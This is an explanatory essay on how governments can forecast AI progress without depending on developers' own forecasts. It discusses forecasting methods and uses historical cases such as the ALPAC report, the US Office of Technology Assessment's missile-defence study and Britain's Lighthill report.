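# Can governments forecast AI capabilities without relying on developers' own forecasts?

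## What horizon scanning is, and how governments depend on AI developers

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy. Governments have practised it, under various names, for about half a century, on subjects including food supply, ageing and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. These developers hold most of the evidence about what the next models will be able to do, and they have a financial interest in what governments believe about it. Whether governments can forecast AI progress without relying on developers' own forecasts therefore depends partly on forecasting methods and partly on who supplies the evidence.

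### The vocabulary

Horizon scanning is the systematic examination of information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. This definition comes from a 2013 review by Sir Jon Day and is used in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, published by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the British prime minister and cabinet. Scanners look for weak signals, developments that look like noise on their own but may be part of a pattern. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science recommends starting with no more than ten people, each of whom writes one short note a week about something they have read. After six weeks, the group sorts the resulting notes, up to sixty of them, by likelihood and impact. In a recent example involving AI, the *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* from Britain's financial regulator,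 the Financial Conduct Authority, officials picked out AI tools that change how people budget and save, and "synthetic crime", meaning fraud that uses fake audio and video.

Horizon scanning is one part of foresight, the practice of preparing for several possible futures. For example, in its work on AI since 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has worked with more than 70 experts to identify what was most uncertain about AI. Departments now test policies against the resulting scenarios, each a coherent account of one possible future. In "Take-Off", one of the five scenarios in the office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

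A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity, with a date and preferably a probability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of specialists how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. The specialists' median answer was 20.4%. A group of superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, gave 20.5%. Both numbers appear in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

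Technology assessment is an expert study, written for decision makers, of a technology's prospects and consequences. *Technology Assessment*, by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, includes indirect and delayed effects in its definition. GAO's study of generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers energy, water and risks to people, and ends with policy options, including keeping current policies. Such studies often contain forecasts. GAO cited an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres, which used about 4% of US electricity in 2022, could use 6% in 2026, but found it unclear how much of that use was due to generative AI.

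### What scoring requires

Anyone can score a forecast once its date arrives. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On the Millennium question, a forecaster at 20.4% scores 0.04 if the answer is no and 0.63 if it is yes, while a forecaster at 40% scores 0.16 if no and 0.36 if yes. A single question shows little about skill, since even an excellent forecaster will sometimes give a 20% probability to something that then happens. Averages over many questions show who forecasts well.

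The wording of a forecasting question matters as much as the number. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore put the chance of a solution by 2027 at 2%. His forecast was mostly a judgment on those rules, and a minister who took it as a judgment on AI's mathematical ability would have misread it badly. The panel's organisers also misreported a result by misstating what the question had asked. They first said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but later revised the claim because the question had asked about a share of panelists, not a probability, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing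 LEAP* (LEAP is the name of the panel).

A scenario without a probability cannot be scored for accuracy. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this, describing scenarios as "neither good nor bad, wrong nor right". In its set of five scenarios for 2030, it left likelihoods out of scope and added that the real future could mix elements of all five or move from one to another. A set that runs from slowdown to take-off will include something close to the truth almost whatever happens. This is useful for testing whether a policy would survive very different conditions, but it does not show whether the people who wrote the scenarios are good at forecasting AI.

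GO-Science argues for working this way because forecasting models project past trends through a fixed picture of how the system works, and they fail over the long run because the system changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, makes the related point that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Both arguments are stronger for planning twenty years ahead than two. A government deciding whether to have a law or a testing laboratory ready by next year needs some view of what is likely to happen by then, and it needs to know how accurate its earlier views were.

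### Four kinds of dependence

Developers can supply a government with opinions, models, internal data or people. A government that stops relying on developers for one of these can still rely on them for another.

Governments get developers' opinions through briefings and published predictions, and also second-hand, through other people's forecasts. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that this statement was the biggest factor in his own forecast, which came down to how seriously to take Hassabis. He settled on 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. A government that bought his forecast as an independent check on developers would have received, in part, a developer's opinion adjusted for his doubts about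 it. Ministers also go to companies directly. When a member of parliament asked about the risks of advanced AI, the British technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress, and he named "close collaboration with industry" among the means.

The second thing governments need is access to models, because nobody can measure what a model does without running it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's own testing body, needs a developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. Only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are free of this requirement. Relying on cooperation leaves the developer some control over what the tester sees. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama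 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, but released a substantially different version to the public. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, can also depend on a developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

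In a newer form of this dependence, analysts use tools made by the companies they are analysing. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting of the RAND study, which recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Humans directed the drafting and checked the facts. GO-Science also mentions AI systems as an aid for gathering scanning material. It is not known whether this biases anyone's conclusions.

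Internal data may be the hardest of the four to replace. It includes how much computing power a developer has, how its models did on unpublished tests, and how much of its own research AI already does. The last of these matters most to anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Such progress could speed up inside a developer well before customers saw any of it. Sarma and colleagues propose that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That is a sensible trigger, but no government can observe it from outside. Developers hold the best evidence, such as productivity metrics and logs of code changes, and outsiders mostly have the testimony of developers' staff.

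Developers have some legitimate reasons for keeping such things private. For training data, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions intellectual property, competitive advantage and security. Whatever the reason, secrecy limits what governments can learn. GAO found it difficult to make definitive statements about the risks of generative AI, in part because private developers do not disclose some key technical information. It also noted that companies mostly do not report how much energy and water the technology uses. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator must know a company's computing power or its models' capabilities to establish jurisdiction, but cannot compel anyone to disclose those facts until it has jurisdiction. California's SB 53, a state law on AI developers, does not require the companies it covers to register. *The Closing Window*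 (2026) argues for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with legal protection for whistleblowers. It argues that without such visibility, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

Governments also depend on AI developers for people, which is the least visible form of dependence. They recruit from AI companies and consult their staff because much of the expertise is there. Shared assumptions are a greater danger than bribery or bad faith. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated. Ten advisers who learned what they know at the same three companies may in effect provide one opinion. GO-Science similarly warns its own staff about groupthink in expert panels. Recruiting widely helps somewhat. The UN Scientific Advisory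 Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* draws on 192 scientists and technologists from many regions and disciplines, but consulting widely does not show governments what an unreleased model can do.

### Why developers' forecasts can err in either direction

A company that expects its next model to be extraordinary has good reason to say so, because optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, as Sarma and colleagues put it, and can help win political support. But they can also persuade regulators that the matter is urgent, and a company facing a strict safety bill or lawsuits over harm does better if its models look ordinary. The RAND team expects that individual laboratories may withhold figures on how much of their own research AI does, partly because they fear regulation and damage to their reputations. So the direction of the error probably depends on the audience, with companies making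 bold public predictions but disclosing few details about the present. This is an inference from incentives, and it can be tested only by comparing companies' past predictions with what happened.

Correcting for the wrong bias can also make forecasts less accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a set of forecasts for 2025 in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI's analyst guessed that respondents had not extended the existing trend and had overestimated laboratories' reluctance to report improvements.

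Insiders can also be wrong without any motive to mislead. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI tools. They were 19% slower with the tools of that time, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Laboratory staff could make a similar mistake when estimating how much AI speeds up their own research, which is a reason to prefer logs to impressions.

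### What a government loses by ignoring them

Still, developers know things that outsiders don't. They have seen the unreleased models, and they know what they intend to build and how much they mean to spend, so their forecasts are partly plans. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the semiconductor industry, and Gordon Moore called it more or less "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A developer that has already ordered next year's computing power can likewise help make its own forecast of next year's models come true.

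The alternatives to developers' forecasts are shaky. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey conducted a year before. The same respondents did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. A government that relied on surveys like this instead of developers' statements would avoid forecasts from companies with a stake in them, but the forecasts it used would be erratic.

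A government can judge how much weight to give a company's forecast by asking what the company would have said if the forecast were wrong. Suppose a firm would announce "two years away" nine times in ten when that is true and six times in ten when it is not. The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which moves a prior belief of 20% to about 27%. That is useful evidence, but far from enough to adopt the firm's date. Spending is usually stronger evidence than announcements, because a firm loses money by sending a false signal. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment among the more robust signals for a similar reason, but caution that whole markets can be wrong.

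### Degrees of independence, and two tests

Governments can depend on AI developers to different degrees. A ministry that repeats a chief executive's predicted date has no independence, while a forecasting panel that weighs the date against other evidence has some. A state laboratory that runs its own tests on a borrowed model depends on the developer for access but not for results, and if the model is open-weight, it doesn't need permission either. Trends in total computing power are further from any one company's control. The RAND study also counts them among the robust signals, but notes that computing power is necessary for capability and does not guarantee it. The study's ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a particular date.

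Two tests apply to every attempt from the 1960s to the present. The first is where the evidence came from, meaning whose opinions, models, data and people were used, and whether the state could have obtained it if the developers had refused. The second is how accurate the forecast proved once its date had passed. Scenarios, and assessments that give no probabilities, allow only a weaker check of whether the outcome fell inside the range and whether the range had ruled anything out. The two results can differ, since an independent body can be badly wrong and a company with a stake in the forecast right. A government needs both results, because even if a forecast based on a developer's word came true, the government can't rely on that source when the developer has a reason to withhold information.

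## The United States, 1966 to 1995: the ALPAC report and the Office of Technology Assessment

The earliest case that allows both tests is an American judgment on machine translation. For about ten years the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid universities and companies to write programs that would translate foreign texts, mostly Russian science, into English. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private society that Congress chartered to advise the government, for an independent opinion. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee wrote *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report.

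### A committee of sceptics

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members were a linguist, the psychologist John Carroll, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. According to Hutchins's retrospective review, *ALPAC* (1996), Hays and Oettinger had left that work disillusioned with its progress. So nobody on the committee was still building a translation system, and the agencies that paid for the study were the developers' customers.

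ALPAC still needed testimony from developers, and some of what it heard was candid. J.C.R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, which had its own translation program, both said they would not advise their employers to open a machine translation service. Such testimony is valuable evidence because a company's expert has little reason to talk down its prospects unless he believes what he is saying.

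The committee defined machine translation as going from source text to useful English without a human translator or editor. By that definition, nobody had yet managed it for general scientific text. When Georgetown University's team tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to bring in human editors. The edited version cost more than an ordinary translation and took slightly longer.

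The committee ran its own experiment on translation quality. Carroll took six English versions of a Russian book about machines and thought, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and eighteen readers who knew it well rated the sentences for clarity on a nine-point scale. No rater saw the same sentence in two versions, and nobody told them which versions came from machines. The students' ratings averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human translations and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for the machine translations. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". The students also took about twice as long to read the machine translations. Carroll noticed that some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, and he warned that reliable averages needed a fairly large sample.

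His reading times went into a calculation of cost. Machine translation was cheap to produce and slow to read, and every additional reader paid for the slowness again. The committee wrote the saving per thousand words as

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H)$$

where $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation, $W$ is the hourly cost of a reader, $N$ is the number of readers, and $T_M$ and $T_H$ are the hours a reader needs for a thousand words of each kind. Human translation from an inexpensive government service cost \$21.60, and raw machine output cost \$7.63. A reader cost \$10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours for the machine's version against 0.08 for the human one. Each reader therefore used up 80 cents of the \$13.97 that the machine saved on production. With 17 readers the machine was still ahead, by 37 cents. With 18 it was behind by 43 cents. One agency routinely distributed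 175 copies, and at that number the machine lost \$126 on every thousand words.

The weak point here is the figure of 175 readers, because the committee counted each copy as one person reading every word, though elsewhere it worried about translations that nobody read. By the same equation, if machine English became as easy to read as human English, the last term would vanish and machine translation would cost less for any number of readers. With 175 readers, it would break even once the machine version took only about half a minute longer to read than the human one per thousand words. The committee had no method for estimating when machine translation might improve that much.

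The ALPAC report concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and no urgent need for it. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee recommended funding linguistics as a science, whatever its practical use, and better tools for human translators. In a German military trial, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text took 66% longer on average than those with one.

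In a covering letter dated July 1966, an Academy official reported a fear that agencies might read the report in isolation and end all support for computational linguistics. The official also passed on Pierce's request for \$2.5 to \$3 million a year for research at four or five centres. Hutchins blames the report for ending substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and for persuading other scientists that the idea was hopeless. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the bloom was "off the rose". Hutchins adds that several projects had closed before the report appeared, and that groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas carried on into the 1970s.

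The committee was right about the systems of its day. Hutchins, who is critical of the report, agrees that their quality was poor and did not seem to justify the spending, but he objects to some of the evidence. Two of the four systems whose garbled output the committee printed were experimental prototypes, and it compared them unfavourably with a 1954 demonstration that IBM and Georgetown had built to handle a restricted set of sentences. In a trial of editing machine output, eight translators found the work harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier, and six noticed little difference, but the committee quoted at length from a translator who disliked it. Hutchins also thinks the research had cost about \$12 or \$13 million, not the \$20 million the committee gave.

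The report was a much worse guide to the longer run, although the committee forecast very little. It put no date on "immediate", and it conceded that nobody could rule out a sudden success, which it thought very unlikely. It also printed a letter from Victor Yngve of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical but said it was anybody's guess how soon. But many people took "no predictable prospect" to mean "no prospect". In 1970 the Air Force installed Systran, a descendant of one of the programs whose output the committee had printed as typical. People used it even though its English was crude. Google opened a free translation service to the public in 2006, and machine translation good enough to use without an editor is now common.

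The committee's independence did not protect it from this error. Its members had measured existing programs, which gave them almost no information about later programs that would learn from enormous collections of translated text. Pierce came close to seeing this when he wrote that small-scale experiments had proved deceptive, and that researchers would meet the real problems only with large dictionaries and bodies of text. The members also judged the future by the needs of the government, which had translators to spare, and so overlooked the needs of international commerce, as Hutchins points out. Experts who have left a field in disappointment are not neutral about it, and neither are those who still make a living in it. The mathematician James Lighthill's sceptical review of AI had a comparable effect on funding in Britain a few years later.

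### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

ALPAC was a committee convened to answer a single question. Some members of Congress wanted a permanent body, for a reason that resembles the present worry about AI developers. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money" once Congress approved a programme. He said that presidents had scientific advisers but Congress had no independent source of its own. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service, a research arm of Congress, traces the argument from Bartlett's complaint to the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early indications of the probable good and bad effects of new technology.

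A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. The board chose a director for a term of up to six years, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. A study could begin only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

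When the OTA received a request, staff checked whether the office had the people for it and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then took a proposal to the board, which decided whether to go ahead. The project team recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which could include companies with a stake in the technology. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Its members did not have to agree, because the office wanted a wide range of views and kept sole responsibility for the conclusions. The OTA could therefore use companies' knowledge without letting them decide the findings. Contractors supplied data and case studies. After staff and outside experts had reviewed the draft and the director had approved it, the board authorised its release. The report set out policy options and their likely consequences,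 and left the choice to Congress.

The office had a staff of about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. More than half of the researchers held doctorates, and about 40% were on temporary appointments for particular studies. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year served on its panels or attended its workshops. Its budget grew from \$2 million in fiscal year 1974 to \$21.3 million in 1995, equivalent to \$33.4 million in 2019 prices according to the Congressional Research Service. It produced about 750 documents in all, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment took one to two years, and 18 months on average according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

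The OTA also had legal powers that few forecasting bodies have. It could require information from any executive agency, and its board could subpoena witnesses and documents. But Congress barred it from running laboratories or test facilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, can run tests but cannot demand access.

### Checking a developer's claims: missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to defend the country against nuclear missiles. A Pentagon agency, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran it together with the contractors who hoped to build the system. As Bartlett had described earlier, the people who told Congress what the technology could do were also asking it for money.

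The OTA's first contribution was a 1984 study by the physicist Ashton Carter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, responded by accusing people at the OTA of putting "the political goal of discrediting SDI" ahead of balance and of disclosing highly sensitive information. The OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, had three outside analysts review the study. They commended it and told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage replied that the three were unsympathetic to strategic defence. The same Heritage paper still praised the OTA's quality control in general and said that Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbies and the executive.

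In a fuller report in 1985, the Office of Technology Assessment said it had tried to clarify the debate, not resolve it. It could hardly have done more, because the programme was new and the SDIO had no specific design to examine. Congress then passed a law ordering a more detailed study of whether the system was feasible, whether it could survive an attack on itself, and whether anyone could write the software. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) was the public version of that study.

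For this study the OTA had close to the best access an outside body can hope for. Its advisory panel included executives from Hughes Aircraft, Honeywell and McDonnell Douglas, and scientists from the national weapons laboratories. The SDIO's chief scientist attended as an observer. Staff from Boeing, Lockheed, TRW and about thirty other organisations provided information and ideas. The panel also included critics, among them the computer scientist David Parnas, who had argued in a 1985 article that the software was not feasible. The OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987 and then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The SDIO helped to break the deadlock, but the Defense Department still withheld the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. The OTA complained in its preface that withholding them stifled debate at home without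 denying adversaries anything they did not already know.

On most of the questions that mattered, the programme office and the OTA disagreed.

| Question | SDIO | OTA |
|---|---|---|
| When could a first system be in place? | Initial deployment in the early 1990s | No start before 1995, and completion at the end of the decade or later |
| What would it achieve? | Soviet planners would lose confidence in the outcome of an attack | It might destroy anywhere from a few warheads to a modest fraction of them |
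| Would its satellites survive? | Protective measures could meet the threat | Nuclear anti-satellite weapons could severely degrade the first two phases |
| Would the software work? | The problems were manageable and adequate testing was possible | There was a significant probability of catastrophic failure in the first real battle |

The OTA argued that large programs, such as those that run the long-distance telephone network, become dependable only after long use and correction of their faults. A missile defence would get no such period, because its first real use would presumably be its only one, and nobody could test it realistically in peacetime. Its requirements would keep changing, and shooting at missiles in mid-flight would probably make its software more complex than any existing system's. The OTA found little sign of progress on methods for testing such software or changing it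 safely, and it thought software engineering was improving too slowly for the problem to ease much "in the foreseeable future". The SDIO answered that the military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence without complete system testing.

A year later, the Heritage Foundation published a longer reply, *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which argued mainly that the critics had imagined one huge program in a central computer. A newer scheme, Brilliant Pebbles, would put a small computer in each of thousands of cheap interceptors, so that one failure would not bring down the rest. A Pentagon study group had estimated that a system with no coordination between interceptors would need only 20% more weapons to match a perfectly coordinated one. This is a good answer to the worry about complexity but a weaker one to the worry about testing,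 since thousands of interceptors running the same program would share any undiscovered mistake. Heritage proposed exhaustive simulation, but simulations can include only the attacks that the people writing them have thought of.

Heritage also complained about the press, and there it was right. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. The Office of Technology Assessment had written "significant probability", which it explained as "large enough to take seriously". That could mean 10% or 60%. The Office defined catastrophic failure numerically, as a loss of 90% or more of the system's performance, but gave no range for its probability. Even a rough range would have made the finding harder for newspapers to misreport and shown Congress how worried the analysts were.

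Nobody can check the software forecast, because the system was never built. The Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States gave up the phased plan in the early 1990s. In 2004 it began putting interceptors into silos for a much smaller, ground-based defence. The OTA was right that nothing would be in place before 1995, but this is only weak evidence of forecasting skill, because politics was a large part of the reason. The OTA gave Congress a view of what the technology could do at the time that differed from the programme office's, even though most of the underlying data came from that office and its contractors.

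This was possible because Congress had ordered the study by law and the SDIO needed Congress's money every year. By default, a private AI company with its own investors faces neither pressure, whatever access the US government has since secured.

The OTA's *Information Technology R&D: Critical Trends and Issues* (1985) included AI as one of four case studies, alongside advanced computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering, but focused mainly on the health of American research. The missile study is more useful for forecasting AI, even though AI was not its subject, because the analysts answered a hard question about the future of computing, namely how far anyone can trust a complex system before its first use under real conditions. They based their answer on how people come to trust software and hardly at all on what computers could do in 1988.

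### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and set out to shrink the government, including Congress's own staff. In 1995 they ended the OTA's funding, leaving it \$3.6 million to shut down. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge, said the OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and of the GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, though he granted that it had "done a good job". Another Republican, Henry Hyde, supported a plan to cut 50 of the OTA's 190 jobs and move the rest to the Congressional Research Service with \$15 million of the \$22 million budget. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the transfer never happened.

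Others have given different accounts of the OTA. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often arrived "well after the decisions had been made". A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* argued that Republicans opposed reviving the office mainly because they believed it had lent scientific authority to liberal ideas. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the OTA's existence, so Republicans had grounds for suspicion even if every study was fair. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later defended that work, saying the OTA had seen that the technology would not work as its promoters claimed and had said so.

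In hindsight, the duplication argument looks the weakest of these. Within seven years Congress was paying the GAO to carry out technology assessments on a trial basis, which would have been unnecessary if the GAO had already been doing them. The OTA's cost of \$21 million a year also explains little, except as a symbol. Slowness was the most common complaint, but the Congressional Research Service quotes an assessment that both supporters and detractors made it, so it cannot explain why they disagreed. Distrust was probably the most important cause, though nobody can prove this from speeches in which Packard praised the staff. An office that checks the claims of a favoured programme will look partisan to the programme's supporters whether or not it is fair. The OTA had this problem even though its board had equal numbers from each party.

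### The successors

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so reviving the OTA would require only money and a new board, but Congress has not done so despite several attempts by advocates. In 2018 the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued in *Bring in the Nerds* that bringing back the OTA was the easiest way for Congress to strengthen its knowledge of technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2019 the House voted \$6 million to restart the office, but the final spending act left the money out. That same year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, did not evaluate a revival because, one of its panel members explained, Congress had consistently chosen not to do it for 25 years.

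The GAO has instead taken over part of the OTA's work. Its trial began with a study of biometric technology, such as fingerprint and face recognition, for border control. Congress wanted the result by June 2002 and received it that November. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give the GAO \$30 million for a proper centre. By April 2020 the agency had published 16 technology assessments in eighteen years, fewer than the full assessments among the OTA's 750 documents. In 2019 the GAO expanded this work by setting up a team for science, technology assessment and analytics, with 49 people and plans for as many as 140. The GAO's handbook for its assessors covers independence and how to draft policy options, so it continues the OTA's practice of offering them.

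The GAO has a weaker legal basis for this work, however. As of 2020, no statute specifically authorized it to do technology assessment, and it worked from instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. The National Academy of Public Administration also found that no agency expressly took responsibility for producing horizon scans for Congress. It wanted a new congressional science adviser to do that work, with help from the GAO.

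In 2025 the executive branch moved to close two of its own offices that looked further ahead. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had compared long-term military trends since the 1970s. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it around the department's current priorities. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the end of the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, the intelligence community's public report on the next two decades. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had violated professional standards and served a political agenda. The OTA had also been accused of bias, but the critics of these two offices ran the departments concerned and did not have to persuade Congress first.

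### Slow studies and fast technology

Eighteen months was acceptable for a study of missile defence, whose promoters were planning phases that would run into the 2000s, but AI moves faster. If an AI ability doubles every six months, it grows eightfold during an average OTA study, and any measurement from the first month is badly out of date on publication. The GAO plans its work so that a report can come out within 12 months, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey of technology assessment bodies that serve parliaments. At the same rate of progress, the ability would still grow fourfold in that time.

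Some of the delay was avoidable. A writer in Governing, a magazine about public administration, blames the OTA's practice of finding about 20 new people for every study and bringing them in for three one-day reviews. He suggests standing committees, each responsible for a group of technologies. These would probably save months, but permanent advisers might come to share each other's assumptions. Better panels would not have shortened the nine months between the classified missile report and the public one, a delay caused by secrecy.

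Some findings also go out of date much faster than others. The scores that Carroll's students gave to three translation programs were of little use within a few years. The committee's cost equation still works, and an official could put in today's prices and reading times and get a correct answer. The OTA's reasoning about software that nobody can test under real conditions also still holds. A study lasting a year or more can therefore be useful for a fast-moving technology if it focuses on how to judge a system and what evidence would change the conclusion, and leaves the measurements for someone to update.

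The OTA also gave Congress briefings, testimony and short papers, so Congress did not have to wait for the long reports. A modern equivalent could send out fresh test results the same way, but it would need a source for them. The OTA could not run a test facility, and the GAO's assessors work from published literature, interviews, expert groups, surveys and documents they request. For an unreleased AI model, assessors using those methods would mostly be relying on the developer's own figures.

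## Britain and Japan, 1971 to 2016: the Lighthill report, Delphi surveys and the Foresight programme

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, had much the same problem as the American Congress, because the people who understood artificial intelligence were the ones applying for money to work on it. Edinburgh University, one of the two main British centres, was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician, famous for his work on fluid dynamics, who had never worked in AI.

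### An outsider's verdict

Lighthill spent about two months on the report, reading the literature and drawing on letters from and conversations with about fifty scientists, including the leading AI researchers in Britain and the United States. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, reports from Lighthill's papers that he charged for 39 working days at £12.60 a day. Agar also found that the council had given this apparently independent inquiry a preliminary steer, which Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, connects with the council's worries about the cost of computers. Lighthill was therefore independent of the researchers he was judging, but less independent of the council, which would use his judgement to decide on grants.

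Lighthill's survey, dated July 1972, appeared early in 1973 in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), alongside comments from four other scientists. He approved of automation with a definite purpose and of computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the general work meant to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". In this work, researchers wrote programs to see, reason or use language and tested them on chessboards and toy blocks. He doubted that AI was a single field.

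Lighthill's main technical argument was that programs that search for solutions face a combinatorial explosion, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. With 20 choices at each step, there are 64 million sequences of six steps and 1.28 billion of seven, so a computer twenty times as fast can look only one step further. He argued that programs escaped this only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem, so the intelligence was human and did not carry over to other problems.

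Some "able and respected" scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought this goal "as remote as ever". He reported that those who had studied the work generally thought nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000.

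Governments rarely go back to check advice of this kind, but Martin Lam, a former civil servant, did so in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990). The table compares his findings with what has happened since.

| Lighthill, 1972 | Lam's check, 1990 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Machines were making good progress at reading print | Right, with products on sale | Routine |
| Reading handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Mainly right, except for checking signatures | Phones and postal sorting machines do it |
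| Money spent on recognising ordinary speech was "wholly wasted" | Still right, with no system for continuous speech on the market | Phones transcribe ordinary speech |
| Prospects for commercially useful translation programs were poor | Too harsh, since several were on sale, though people had to edit the output | Free services often need no editor |
| Plans for programs that generate new teaching material were "untimely and unpromising" | Still right | Chatbots write lessons on request |
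| Neural networks might help to explain the brain | Missed their use in computing, which had begun | All frontier models are neural networks |

Lam concluded that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. The last column shows him wrong more often than right, but the two doubts he dated both held. He wrote that the 1970s were the wrong decade for the teaching programs, and he gave the end of the century for general learning systems. His undated verdicts, such as the one on handwriting, have not held up. On translation, he relied on the ALPAC report and treated its judgement of existing programs as a judgement of the subject's prospects.

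Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion is still sound, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write in the knowledge that cuts the search down. A modern language model learns that knowledge from enormous amounts of text by predicting which words come next. Lighthill considered machine learning and dismissed it on the evidence of speech programs that could learn only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Nobody in 1972 had the data or the computing power to show him anything better.

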